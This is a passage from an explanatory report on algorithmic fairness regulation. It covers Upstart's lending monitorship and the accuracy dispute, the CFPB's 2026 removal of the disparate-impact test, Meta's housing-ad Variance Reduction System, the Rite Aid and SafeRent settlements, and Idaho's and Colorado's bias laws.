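The CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter* reported Upstart's results in August 2019. The company's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional model, at interest rates that were 16% lower on average. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested, and no disparity required further analysis. The bureau did not replicate these calculations.

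Such gains help the people who receive them, but they do not show that the gap between groups narrowed. Suppose a traditional model approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.80. If approvals rise by 29% for white applicants and 23% for Black applicants, the rates become 64.5% and 49.2%, and the ratio falls to 0.76. The bureau did not publish which groups gained most. Relman Colfax later argued against using a traditional model as the benchmark, because traditional credit scores themselves cause large racial disparities.

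A second letter, in November 2020, required more of Upstart, which had to test its model's impact and accuracy by group and research less discriminatory approaches. The letter was to last until November 2023, and Upstart had to notify the CFPB before making significant changes. In April 2022 Upstart gave notice that it wanted to add many new variables. When the bureau said it needed time to evaluate them, the company asked to end the letter, even though this meant giving up immunity from federal charges. The bureau ended it that June. Upstart said it had to keep its models accurate during a period of economic change, according to Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company’s request to end no action letter* (2022).

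### The agreement to appoint a monitor

The monitorship arose from a dispute about colleges. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published quotes from Upstart's website for a hypothetical 24-year-old who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student debt. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University, which serves many Hispanic students, would have paid $1,724 more. Upstart replied that changes to its model and the test applicant's credit report while the group was collecting quotes explained about half the difference. The group denied that any relevant change had occurred in that period.

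Upstart had sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight tiers, mainly by their students' admission test scores, and more than 95% of historically Black colleges were in the lower half. After criticism from senators and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, Upstart began grouping colleges by their graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the income figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group. If graduates of one of these colleges earn 10% more than the average for such colleges, Upstart treats it like a college outside the group whose graduates earn 10% more than the average for the other colleges. This removes the average income difference between the two groups. The monitor tested the model only after these changes, so its results do not show whether they helped.

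Upstart and the two groups signed the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) on 1 December 2020. Upstart agreed to pay up to $1.75 million for the monitor's work and to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. The groups promised not to sue Upstart over lending discrimination in the meantime. If either side broke the agreement, the other could end it but generally could not go to court to enforce it.

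The monitor's task was to look for alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness", a phrase the agreement did not define. The later impasse was largely about what it meant. The agreement also barred the monitor from publishing Upstart's specific test results, so the public reports usually give changes and thresholds without the underlying approval rates.

### Tests for proxies, prices and approvals

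Relman Colfax, working with a data firm and a statistician, first checked for close proxies, which are inputs that help a model mainly because they stand in for a protected trait. A small geographic area, for example, may stand in for race. Using a close proxy may count as disparate treatment even if the model has no disparate impact.

The monitor trained separate models to predict borrowers' race from Upstart's inputs, and compared them with random guesses that matched each group's share of borrowers. It scored them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the PPV with the share of cases found. Random guessing scored 0.434, and the two models that used Upstart's inputs scored 0.495 and 0.480. No single input stood out as a strong predictor of race. A later test gave a similar result for sex. Some inputs did help identify people aged 62 or over, but the monitor found no evidence that this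 was the main reason those inputs predicted repayment. Upstart agreed to limit how well some of those inputs could distinguish older applicants.

These results make a crude racial proxy unlikely but do not rule out a subtler one. A machine-learning model can combine inputs that each reveal little about race into a signal that correlates with it, and the monitor could not inspect those combinations.

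Upstart's price and approval gaps needed separate tests because the same difference in predicted risk can produce a price gap at one bank and an approval gap at another. Upstart's core model predicts default and early repayment, a second program turns these predictions into an interest rate, and a third approves the applicant if that rate is below the lender's maximum. If Upstart sets someone's rate at 25%, a bank with a 20% maximum refuses the loan and a bank with a 30% maximum offers it at 25%.

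To compare prices, the monitor divided the difference between two groups' average rates by the standard deviation of all rates, and treated a result above 0.30 as large enough to matter. If the standard deviation were 6 percentage points, the threshold would be a difference of 1.8 points. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher rates, but none of the differences reached the threshold.

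For approvals, the monitor looked for an impact ratio below 0.90. It set a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule in employment because developers can change an automated credit model and measure the effect more easily than employers can with most hiring tests. The threshold also prevents a small loss for one group from ruling out a useful alternative, such as a model that would raise the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lower it for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

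In data from early 2021, only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90. Women were also approved less often than men, but by a smaller margin, while Hispanic, Asian and older applicants were approved more often than their comparison groups. The ratio for Black applicants was still below the threshold in the first quarter of 2022. The monitor did not adjust for applicants' credit histories, because doing so would assume that the existing criteria were justified and that no better ones existed. It stressed that such a gap is common in credit models and does not prove a violation, but under its method the gap was enough to require a search for an alternative.

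### The model the monitor thought viable

The search produced many models, and the third report focuses on two. Relman Colfax measured their performance with Upstart's error score, which covers default and early repayment. A lower score is better.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
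| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Expected annual return on loans | 0.45 percentage points lower | 1.27 percentage points lower |

Both models also improved the ratio for Hispanic applicants. Upstart earns a fee for each accepted loan, so either model would have raised its direct revenue. Its partners would have borne the expected loss, and Upstart might have suffered if they took their money elsewhere.

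The monitor treated the profit figures cautiously. They are based on the assumption that Upstart's existing model predicts every borrower's behaviour correctly, so any loan that an alternative model would price differently tends to look like a mistake. In an analysis of loans from 2017 and early 2018, the existing model and both alternatives predicted more defaults than occurred, and Model 4 overestimated them least. The figures also leave out people who would have repaid but would be refused by the models.

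When the monitor looked only at default, Model 2 identified defaulters about as well as the existing model. Model 4 missed more of the people who defaulted, but a larger share of those it flagged did default. Approving borrowers who cannot repay may harm them as well as the lender. The monitor concluded that a court would probably accept Model 2 as a viable alternative and did not recommend Model 4.

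Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor could not recommend that it adopt Model 2. The monitor instead asked Upstart to apply the same method to future models. The monitor had also said it would not recommend an alternative that predicted risk much less accurately for some groups, but Relman Colfax acknowledges in its final report (2024) that it never tested Model 2 for this. Model 2 might therefore have narrowed the approval gap while making the score less well calibrated by race, a conflict that this kind of search is supposed to limit.

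### Where the two sides disagreed

The monitor and Upstart both accepted that measured accuracy is uncertain, but they calculated that uncertainty differently. Upstart tests a model by dividing its loan records into parts, training the model on all but one, and measuring its error on the one left out. It repeats this until it has tested on every part. The monitor calculated the average error over five parts and the standard error of that average, which was 10 points. It would treat an alternative as comparable if its average error was no more than 10 points above the existing model's. Upstart instead compared the two models on each part and calculated the uncertainty of the difference in error.

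The two methods can give opposite answers, as these invented figures show.

| Part of the data used for testing | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 484 | 4 |
| 2 | 500 | 506 | 6 |
| 3 | 510 | 514 | 4 |
| 4 | 490 | 495 | 5 |
| 5 | 520 | 526 | 6 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| Standard error of the average | 7.1 | | 0.4 |

The alternative is comparable under the monitor's rule because 505 is within 7.1 points of 500. But it is clearly worse under Upstart's rule, because it performs worse on every part and the average difference is more than ten times its standard error.

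Upstart's statistical point is sound. Some sets of loans are harder for both models to predict, and comparing the models on the same loans removes this variation, which is irrelevant to which model is better. Upstart also argued that its position differs from an ordinary bank's because its business depends on offering the most accurate predictions it can to lenders and investors who care a great deal about accuracy. Its practice supports this argument, since it generally replaces its model only when a new one is significantly more accurate, and typically requires a gain of at least 1 point to justify the change. That makes its objection to a loss of 4.8 points plausible.

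The monitor replied that a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. Upstart deploys a model knowing that its error may be 10 points higher than the average, so it must regard performance in that range as good enough. Courts have accepted a similar argument in hiring, where employers may treat applicants as equal if their test scores differ by less than the test's measurement error.

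The monitor also ran an experiment to see whether small differences last. It trained one model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans from before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of five parts of the data. This suggests that such differences may not last, but the monitor used a simpler model than Upstart's and had chosen the alternative's inputs with the help of later data, which may have affected the result.

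Its most persuasive argument was against a stricter rule that would reject any alternative scoring worse than the existing model. Developers build the existing model to score as well as possible on one measure, so an alternative will usually score a little worse on it. Under the stricter rule, a lender will therefore "rarely if ever" adopt an alternative, and even an elaborate search becomes "window-dressing".

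Upstart's method is the better way to find out whether an alternative model is less accurate, but it does not show whether the loss of accuracy matters. The monitor was right to ask that question, but its range is a poor way to answer it. The standard error of an average is roughly the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tests, so the range shrinks as a lender runs more tests. The monitor estimated that running 15 tests instead of five would narrow Upstart's range to about 5 points, though it thought that figure was probably too narrow. Model 2 would still have qualified, by 0.2 points. A lender that ran few tests would have a wide range and would have to accept larger losses of accuracy. A limit stated in money or extra defaults would avoid this problem, but the two sides never agreed on one.

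Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and impact tests before every model update. It also developed its own search method, which uses a second model to detect disparities in the first and adjust the first model's training to reduce them. For impact ratios, Upstart planned to use this method only below 0.80, citing its cost, and to use a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90. The company said its approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this.

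Upstart's main counter-offer was a special purpose credit programme, which Regulation B allows for disadvantaged groups. If Upstart's lending partners chose to take part, the programme would have offered lower rates to some applicants based on the census tract where they lived, without changing the model's predictions. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it, without giving a view on its merits. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the standard of accuracy still in dispute.

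### The end of the effects test

The final report asked regulators to publish what they expect of lenders searching for less discriminatory alternatives. In 2023 a CFPB official had called rigorous searches "a critical component" of compliance, but the bureau had not said how much accuracy a lender could be expected to give up. The bureau's next formal step removed the duty to search. A final rule published on 22 April 2026 deletes the effects test from Regulation B, effective 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The rule carries out several executive orders, including a 2025 order against disparate-impact liability, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules*.

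The earlier commentary said that Congress intended an effects test for credit. Under the new rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims, a position the bureau had never taken before, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact to supervise lenders or bring cases, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

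The bureau's reading removes the legal reason for a lender in Upstart's position to search for less discriminatory alternatives. The monitor's case for Model 2 depended on predicting that a court would find it an adequate substitute, a question that arises only if disparate impact is unlawful. Lenders still have reason to test for proxies, because disparate treatment remains illegal. The same rule also places new conditions and prohibitions on special purpose credit programmes, the kind of remedy Upstart had offered in place of the monitor's.

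Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading, and several federal courts had previously allowed disparate-impact claims under the Act. Home loans also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this law allows such claims.

States can also act under their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, and that one of its inputs, the cohort default rate, was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. The cohort default rate is the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. In 2007 New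 York's attorney general compared its use to mortgage redlining, and in 2014 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, barred Sallie Mae from using it.

The Massachusetts case relied partly on state consumer protection law, which the federal rule does not change, so a lender that operates nationally still has some reason to look for less discriminatory alternatives. It has more reason to do so for mortgages than for the personal and car loans that Upstart arranges, because the Fair Housing Act does not cover most of those loans.

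## Numerical targets and testing duties set by settlements

In January 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, and the US Justice Department agreed on numerical limits for how far the audience for a housing advertisement could differ by sex and race from the people eligible to see it, and on how many advertisements had to stay within those limits. Upstart and its monitor, by contrast, never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should give up to narrow a gap between groups. Two other settlements relied on testing instead of numerical targets. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, largely because of false matches. In 2024 the tenant-screening company SafeRent agreed to stop scoring people with housing vouchers unless an independent party validated the scores.

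### What Meta agreed to measure

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act. According to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected traits when choosing who received housing advertisements. Meta denied liability. The central remedy applies after an advertiser has chosen an audience, when Meta's software decides who in that audience sees the advertisement, partly by predicting who will click. Even if a landlord targets everyone in a city, the people who see the advertisement can therefore be mostly white or mostly female.

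The settlement compares this actual audience with the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the landlord's criteria and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Both are counted in impressions, the number of times an advertisement appears on someone's screen. The difference is called the variance, although it is not the variance of ordinary statistics:

variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible share − actual share|.

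The measure is the share of impressions that would have to move between groups to make the two audiences match. In this invented example, the first advertisement just meets the settlement's 10% threshold and the second just meets its 5% threshold.

| Group | Eligible share | First advertisement | Second advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Black | 15% | 8% | 10% |
| Hispanic | 15% | 12% | 15% |
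| Other | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Variance | – | 10% | 5% |

Black users receive about half of their proportional share of the first advertisement and two-thirds of their share of the second. If seeing an advertisement counts as selection, their impact ratios are 0.46 and 0.62, well below the four-fifths threshold. The measure allows large losses of exposure for small groups because these losses have little effect on the total.

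The eligible shares also depend on how much people use Meta's platforms. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women, but the women saw twice as many advertisements last month as the men did, the eligible share for women is 67%. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) argues that a fairness goal should not depend on past delivery. Meta could reply that heavy users see more advertisements of every kind.

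Meta's settlement uses parity of exposure, a form of equal selection rates that ignores what people do after seeing an advertisement. Suppose 6% of women and 4% of men would click on an advertisement, and Meta predicts this exactly. The predictions are calibrated, but a system that favours likely clickers will show the advertisement mainly to women and may exceed the settlement's threshold for differences in exposure. The measure also does not compare error rates, which Meta could not calculate because, like employers and lenders, it has no outcomes for the people it passes over. Parity of exposure suits the harm alleged in the complaint, that people never hear about a home. LinkedIn faced a similar choice over job notifications and preferred calibration.

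### How the system changes an audience

Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to meet the settlement's terms. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works. Each time Meta can show someone an advertisement, it holds an auction in which every competing advertisement has a total value:

total value = bid × estimated chance of a click or other action + quality score.

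VRS multiplies the bid by a number that makes the advertisement more or less likely to win. If the bid is 2, the chance of a click 5% and the quality score 0.02, the total value is 2 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12, and the advertisement loses to a rival at 0.13. Multiplying the bid by 1.2 raises the total to 0.14, so the advertisement wins.

The part of Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) that chooses the adjustment does not receive the viewer's sex or race. It uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of variance, and has learned from past data which adjustments tend to reduce the variance. Withholding sex and race may protect Meta against a claim of disparate treatment. But as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out, if the system achieves its goal, the result is the same as if it had used those traits directly.

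Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surname and postal area, as lenders do. Unlike Upstart's monitor, Meta assigns each person to at most one group, and only if the estimated probability for that group exceeds 50%. It then adds random noise to the group totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them.

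The consulting firm Guidehouse, which reviewed Meta's compliance, tested the effect of this noise on invented data. According to its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the average variance was 5.0% without noise and 6.7% with it. Adding noise reduced the share of advertisements within the 5% threshold from 54% to 33%. Noise tends to raise the measured variance because, when two audiences match exactly, any random change creates a difference. For one advertisement, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on the same data.

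The noise therefore usually made the targets harder for Meta to meet. Advertisements with few impressions can be an exception, because Meta does not let a noisy count fall below zero. Mistakes in estimating race tend to have the opposite effect, as in lending.

### The targets and Meta's results

A joint letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the share of housing advertisements that had to meet each threshold. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. The table covers advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, which are the vast majority according to the letter.

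| Measure | Target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, September–December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
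| Race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta exceeded every target in these three periods, including the slightly lower targets for the wider set of advertisements with at least 300 impressions. The final targets still allowed 19% of the larger advertisements to have a variance by race above 10%, and 39% to have one above 5%.

Guidehouse could confirm Meta's arithmetic but not its counts, because it recalculated each period's results from totals that Meta supplied. Its figures matched Meta's exactly. Meta had proposed the firm and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse also tested Meta's methods on invented data, which led Meta to discover a fault in how it sampled eligible users. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 2024) reports that about 10% of samples in late 2023 contained fewer than three-quarters of the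 users requested. The firm calculated that the fault was too small to have changed the verdict.

### What an outside test found

Imana and colleagues tested VRS by buying 36 pairs of advertisements, each with the same content and a budget of $20. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as a housing advertisement to switch VRS on. The advertisements were for other things, such as golf and a hair product, because Meta may reject housing advertisements that lack the label. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, which include race.

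The variance by race was above 10% without VRS in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. For sex, the variance was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 pairs, so the targets for sex may have required little change. The researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the audiences VRS produced, which partly assumes that the system works. But their estimates were close to each group's share of the accounts that Meta matched to the voter list, which makes the result more credible.

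On average, advertisements with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement with VRS. This is levelling down, in which a gap narrows because the better-served group loses without the other gaining. The settlement allows it because the targets apply to each group's share of impressions, not to the number of impressions.

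Imana and colleagues identified two other gaps in the terms. The targets count impressions rather than people, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as evenly delivered by sex. They also give an advertisement with a thousand impressions the same weight as one with a million. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. If housing advertisements are similar, Meta could have met the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers did not find that Meta had done this, but Guidehouse could have checked by comparing the sizes of the advertisements that met and missed the thresholds.

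The loss of reach was avoidable in their tests. Splitting the $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women nearly always reached more people in every group than VRS did. This is good evidence that VRS was not the most efficient way to balance an audience. However, setting budgets by race uses race explicitly, which creates a legal risk that Meta's design seems intended to avoid.

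The latest compliance report listed on the Justice Department's case page covers May to August 2024, and the department's page of compliance updates (2025) was last revised in January 2025. The results published there therefore stop 22 months before the order's term ended on 27 June 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of company policies, shows that Meta still had a special category for housing advertisements on 1 August 2026. Meta's *Ads and Commerce* documentation describes the category's limits, such as a requirement to direct advertisements to all genders. These limits restrict advertisers' choices, whereas VRS corrects Meta's own delivery, so Meta could keep the limits without keeping VRS.

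### False matches at Rite Aid

Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its pharmacies between 2012 and 2020 to find people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. It built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories, according to Progressive Grocer. When a camera matched a customer to one of these images, employees received an alert. For most people in the database, the instruction was "Approach and Identify" (Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*).

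In its complaint, the FTC attributed the harm to incorrect alerts. Retail Dive reported that employees acting on these alerts followed or searched customers, ordered them to leave, called the police, or accused them in front of family and friends. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to test the technology's accuracy, keep out low-quality images or track false matches. It brought the case under its power to stop unfair business practices, so it did not have to prove discrimination under civil rights law. It also alleged that Rite Aid had broken a 2010 data security order.

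The case still concerned where the errors occurred. False matches were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group than in areas where white residents were. Rite Aid also used the system disproportionately in areas where the largest group was not white, according to the privacy group EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition*. People in those areas were therefore more likely to encounter the system, and it was more likely to produce a false match there. Because the comparison is between neighbourhoods, it is only indirect evidence about the error rates for customers of each race.

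The complaint also bears on positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. In business guidance on the case, the FTC says Rite Aid had no reasonable basis for thinking that any given alert was likely to be right. A low false positive rate would not have provided one. Suppose a store has 10,000 visits a week, five of them by people in the database. If the system recognises four of the five and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest (its false positive rate), it produces four correct alerts and about 50 wrong ones, so about 93% of its alerts are wrong.

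The false positive rate suits this task better than it suits predicting reoffending because the true answer already exists. The customer either is or is not the person in the image, and an employee can often find out by asking for identification. A company can also test the software beforehand on photographs of people whose identities it knows, including people the software does not flag, and calculate the false positive rate for each group. Employers and lenders cannot do this. Better images and software can also reduce every kind of error at once, and the conflict between fairness measures matters less as a system approaches perfect accuracy. Perfect accuracy is one of the two cases in which Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the measures can be satisfied together.

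Rite Aid employees could add people to the database on suspicion, so even a correctly matched person might not have stolen anything. If employees suspected Black customers more readily, software with equal false match rates would still spread that bias to other stores.

The Rite Aid order set no maximum error rate. Besides the five-year ban, it required the company to set up a monitoring programme before using such systems again for certain purposes, according to Inside Privacy. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. The company closed its last stores in October 2025, so it never implemented the monitoring programme.

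### Housing vouchers and the SafeRent score

In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, and another tenant sued in May 2022 after a landlord that used SafeRent's scores turned Louis down. She had a housing voucher, through which a public agency pays part of the rent directly to the landlord. The plaintiffs alleged that the score gave weight to credit history and debts unrelated to renting but ignored the voucher. They brought a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, arguing that this harmed Black and Hispanic applicants in particular, and a claim under Massachusetts law for discrimination against voucher holders.

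If the rent is $2,000 a month and the voucher covers $1,450, missed credit card payments may help predict whether the tenant will pay the other $550, but the landlord will receive most of the rent either way. A score that ignores the voucher could therefore overstate the landlord's risk. If voucher holders caused smaller losses than other tenants with the same score, the score would show differential prediction. The case ended before a court decided whether they did.

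SafeRent argued that landlords, not the company, made the housing decisions. The Justice Department and the federal housing department filed a statement arguing that the Fair Housing Act can apply to screening companies. In July 2023 the judge allowed the fair housing claim against SafeRent to proceed, much as another judge later did with the claims against Workday.

In November 2024, the court approved a settlement of about $2.3 million, including lawyers' fees. SafeRent did not admit wrongdoing. It agreed that for five years it would not give landlords scores for applicants with vouchers, or recommend accepting or declining those applicants based on a score, unless a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs had validated the score. In *Ewert*, by contrast, the Canadian prison service could keep using its tools while it studied them.

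Validating the score would not necessarily close a gap in approvals, as with lenders' models. Withholding the score also has limits, because landlords can still see applicants' credit and eviction records and may weigh them as heavily as the software did.

### Who chose the measures and who paid

The Justice Department negotiated its measure with Meta from a strong position. According to its announcement, the settlement would have ended and the case would have gone to court if the department had found the new system inadequate. Meta still had considerable influence because it designed VRS and the terms let it choose which advertisements would miss the thresholds. The FTC chose to focus on false matches in its complaint, and the plaintiffs in the SafeRent case won a say in who would evaluate the score.

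Meta's civil penalty was $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time. Meta also had to build and run VRS, but the outside tests suggest that it passed much of the continuing cost to advertisers. SafeRent paid about twenty times as much as Meta's penalty and lost part of its product. A company in SafeRent's position can avoid validation by leaving the score switched off, while Meta had to meet the limits or stop selling housing advertisements.

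There is little sign that other companies copied these terms. The Justice Department hoped other platforms would follow Meta's example, according to Marketing Dive. FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya called the Rite Aid order "a baseline" for an algorithmic fairness programme, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023). Massachusetts's later case against the lender Earnest also concerned a failure to test, but arose under different laws.

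The clearest imitation was by Meta itself, which voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit advertisements, for which no settlement set targets. Imana and colleagues tested this extension with the hair product advertisement. Without VRS, 60% to 65% of its impressions went to Black users. When the advertisement was labelled as housing, that share fell to about 43%, close to Black users' share of the eligible audience. When it was labelled as employment or credit, the share was still 55% to 60%, and the variance remained above the 10% threshold for housing. The test used only one advertisement, repeated on three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied the system much less strictly where it had not agreed to a numerical target.

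## Laws that require fairness without naming a measure

Several legislatures have required fairness without saying how to measure it. Their rules cover many tools at once, whereas Meta's settlement gave a single company a formula and thresholds. New York City's Local Law 144, which names the impact ratio, is an exception. Idaho considered a statistical definition in 2019 and dropped it within three weeks. Colorado created a duty to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in 2024 and repealed it two years later, before it took effect. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to look for bias in their data, and Singapore's financial regulator asks each bank to choose a measure and defend it.

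### Idaho's definition of "free of bias"

As introduced, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) barred the state and local governments from using a pretrial risk tool until it had been shown to be "free of bias" against every class that discrimination law protects. These tools estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime while on bail. To qualify, a tool had to "predict successfully at the same rate" for people inside and outside protected classes, and its rate of error had to be "balanced" between them.

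The bill did not specify which rates to use. If successful prediction means positive predictive value (PPV) and balanced error means equal false positive and false negative rates, the bill required both of the tests in the COMPAS dispute. In the earlier example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, a tool with false positive and false negative rates of 30% in both groups has a PPV of 70% in the first group and 50% in the second. By Chouldechova's equation, a useful tool could have equal PPVs, false positive rates and false negative rates for these groups only if it never flagged anyone wrongly.

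Successful prediction could instead mean accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right. For a group with base rate p,

accuracy = 1 − FPR + p × (FPR − FNR).

If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, a tool is equally accurate for both only when its false positive rate equals its false negative rate. The tool in the example meets this condition because both rates are 30%, so it is right 70% of the time in each group. A real tool would probably need a different cut-off for each group to do the same.

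On the loosest reading, both phrases refer to overall accuracy, since a tool that is right equally often for two groups is also wrong equally often for them. In the Broward County counts, COMPAS's predictions were correct for 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants. It would nearly have passed this test, even though its false positive rate was almost twice as high for Black defendants.

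The bill also allowed no margin for chance differences. If a tool's true PPV were 60% in two groups, and a county checked 100 flagged people from each, the measured figures would differ by 5 points or more about half the time. The county would also have had to make this comparison for every protected class, including religion, which courts have little reason to record.

On 27 February 2019 the House replaced the bill's whole text with an amendment moved by Representative Chaney. According to the Idaho Legislature's history of the bill, the Senate made further changes, no member of either chamber voted against the final version, and the governor signed it on 28 March. The table compares the original bill with the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019).

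| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of bias | Unequal success or unbalanced error | None |
| Use of an untested tool | Barred | Allowed |
| Validation | Required, with a report on a public website | Not required |
| Records used to build or validate the tool | Open to the public | Open to the public |
| Calculation of a defendant's own score | No specific right to see it | Open to the parties if a court considered the tool or an expert relied on it |
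| Trade secrecy as a reason to withhold records in court | Barred in criminal cases | Barred in criminal and civil cases |

The law Idaho enacted addresses Eric Loomis's complaint about secrecy more than the dispute over measures. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) describes it as the first state law specifically promoting transparency in these tools. An Idaho defendant can find out how much weight a pretrial tool gives to an arrest, which Loomis could not do with COMPAS at sentencing. An outside auditor with the right records could calculate any of the competing measures and argue about which one matters. But the law opens only existing records, and it does not require a county that has never tested its tool to produce results.

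### Colorado's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), known as the Colorado AI Act, applied far more broadly, to AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. It defined algorithmic discrimination as any use of such a system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait.

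The definition used the word "unlawful" and seems to borrow the older categories of disparate treatment and disparate impact, so whether a gap between groups counted would have depended on other statutes. If those statutes changed, the definition would have changed in practice too. An employer could have started with selection rates, as in other hiring cases. Companies already had to obey the other statutes, so the act mainly added a duty to look for discrimination before anyone sued.

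Developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to document how they had evaluated a system and reduced those risks. If they learned that a system had probably caused discrimination, they had 90 days to tell the state attorney general and the system's known users. Most businesses using a system had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year, tell people when they used it, and let them appeal against unfavourable decisions. If a company did all this, the court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

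The impact assessment had to analyse the risk of discrimination and list "any metrics used" to evaluate the system's performance, but it did not have to include a particular metric or figures for each group. An employer could have reported that its tool ranked a good hire above a bad one 75% of the time and added a written discussion of discrimination risks, without publishing an impact ratio.

The act exempted systems used solely for a company's own testing for discrimination, which would have protected a lender that trained alternative models to find one with a smaller gap. It also exempted systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", an exemption later challenged in court.

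### The objection that fairness requires false results

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado act in May 2024 with stated reservations, and within weeks he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor said they wanted to revise it. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 without changing its substance.

The Trump administration went further in its objection. *Executive Order 14365* (2025), signed on 11 December, stated that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs", and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides such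 laws.

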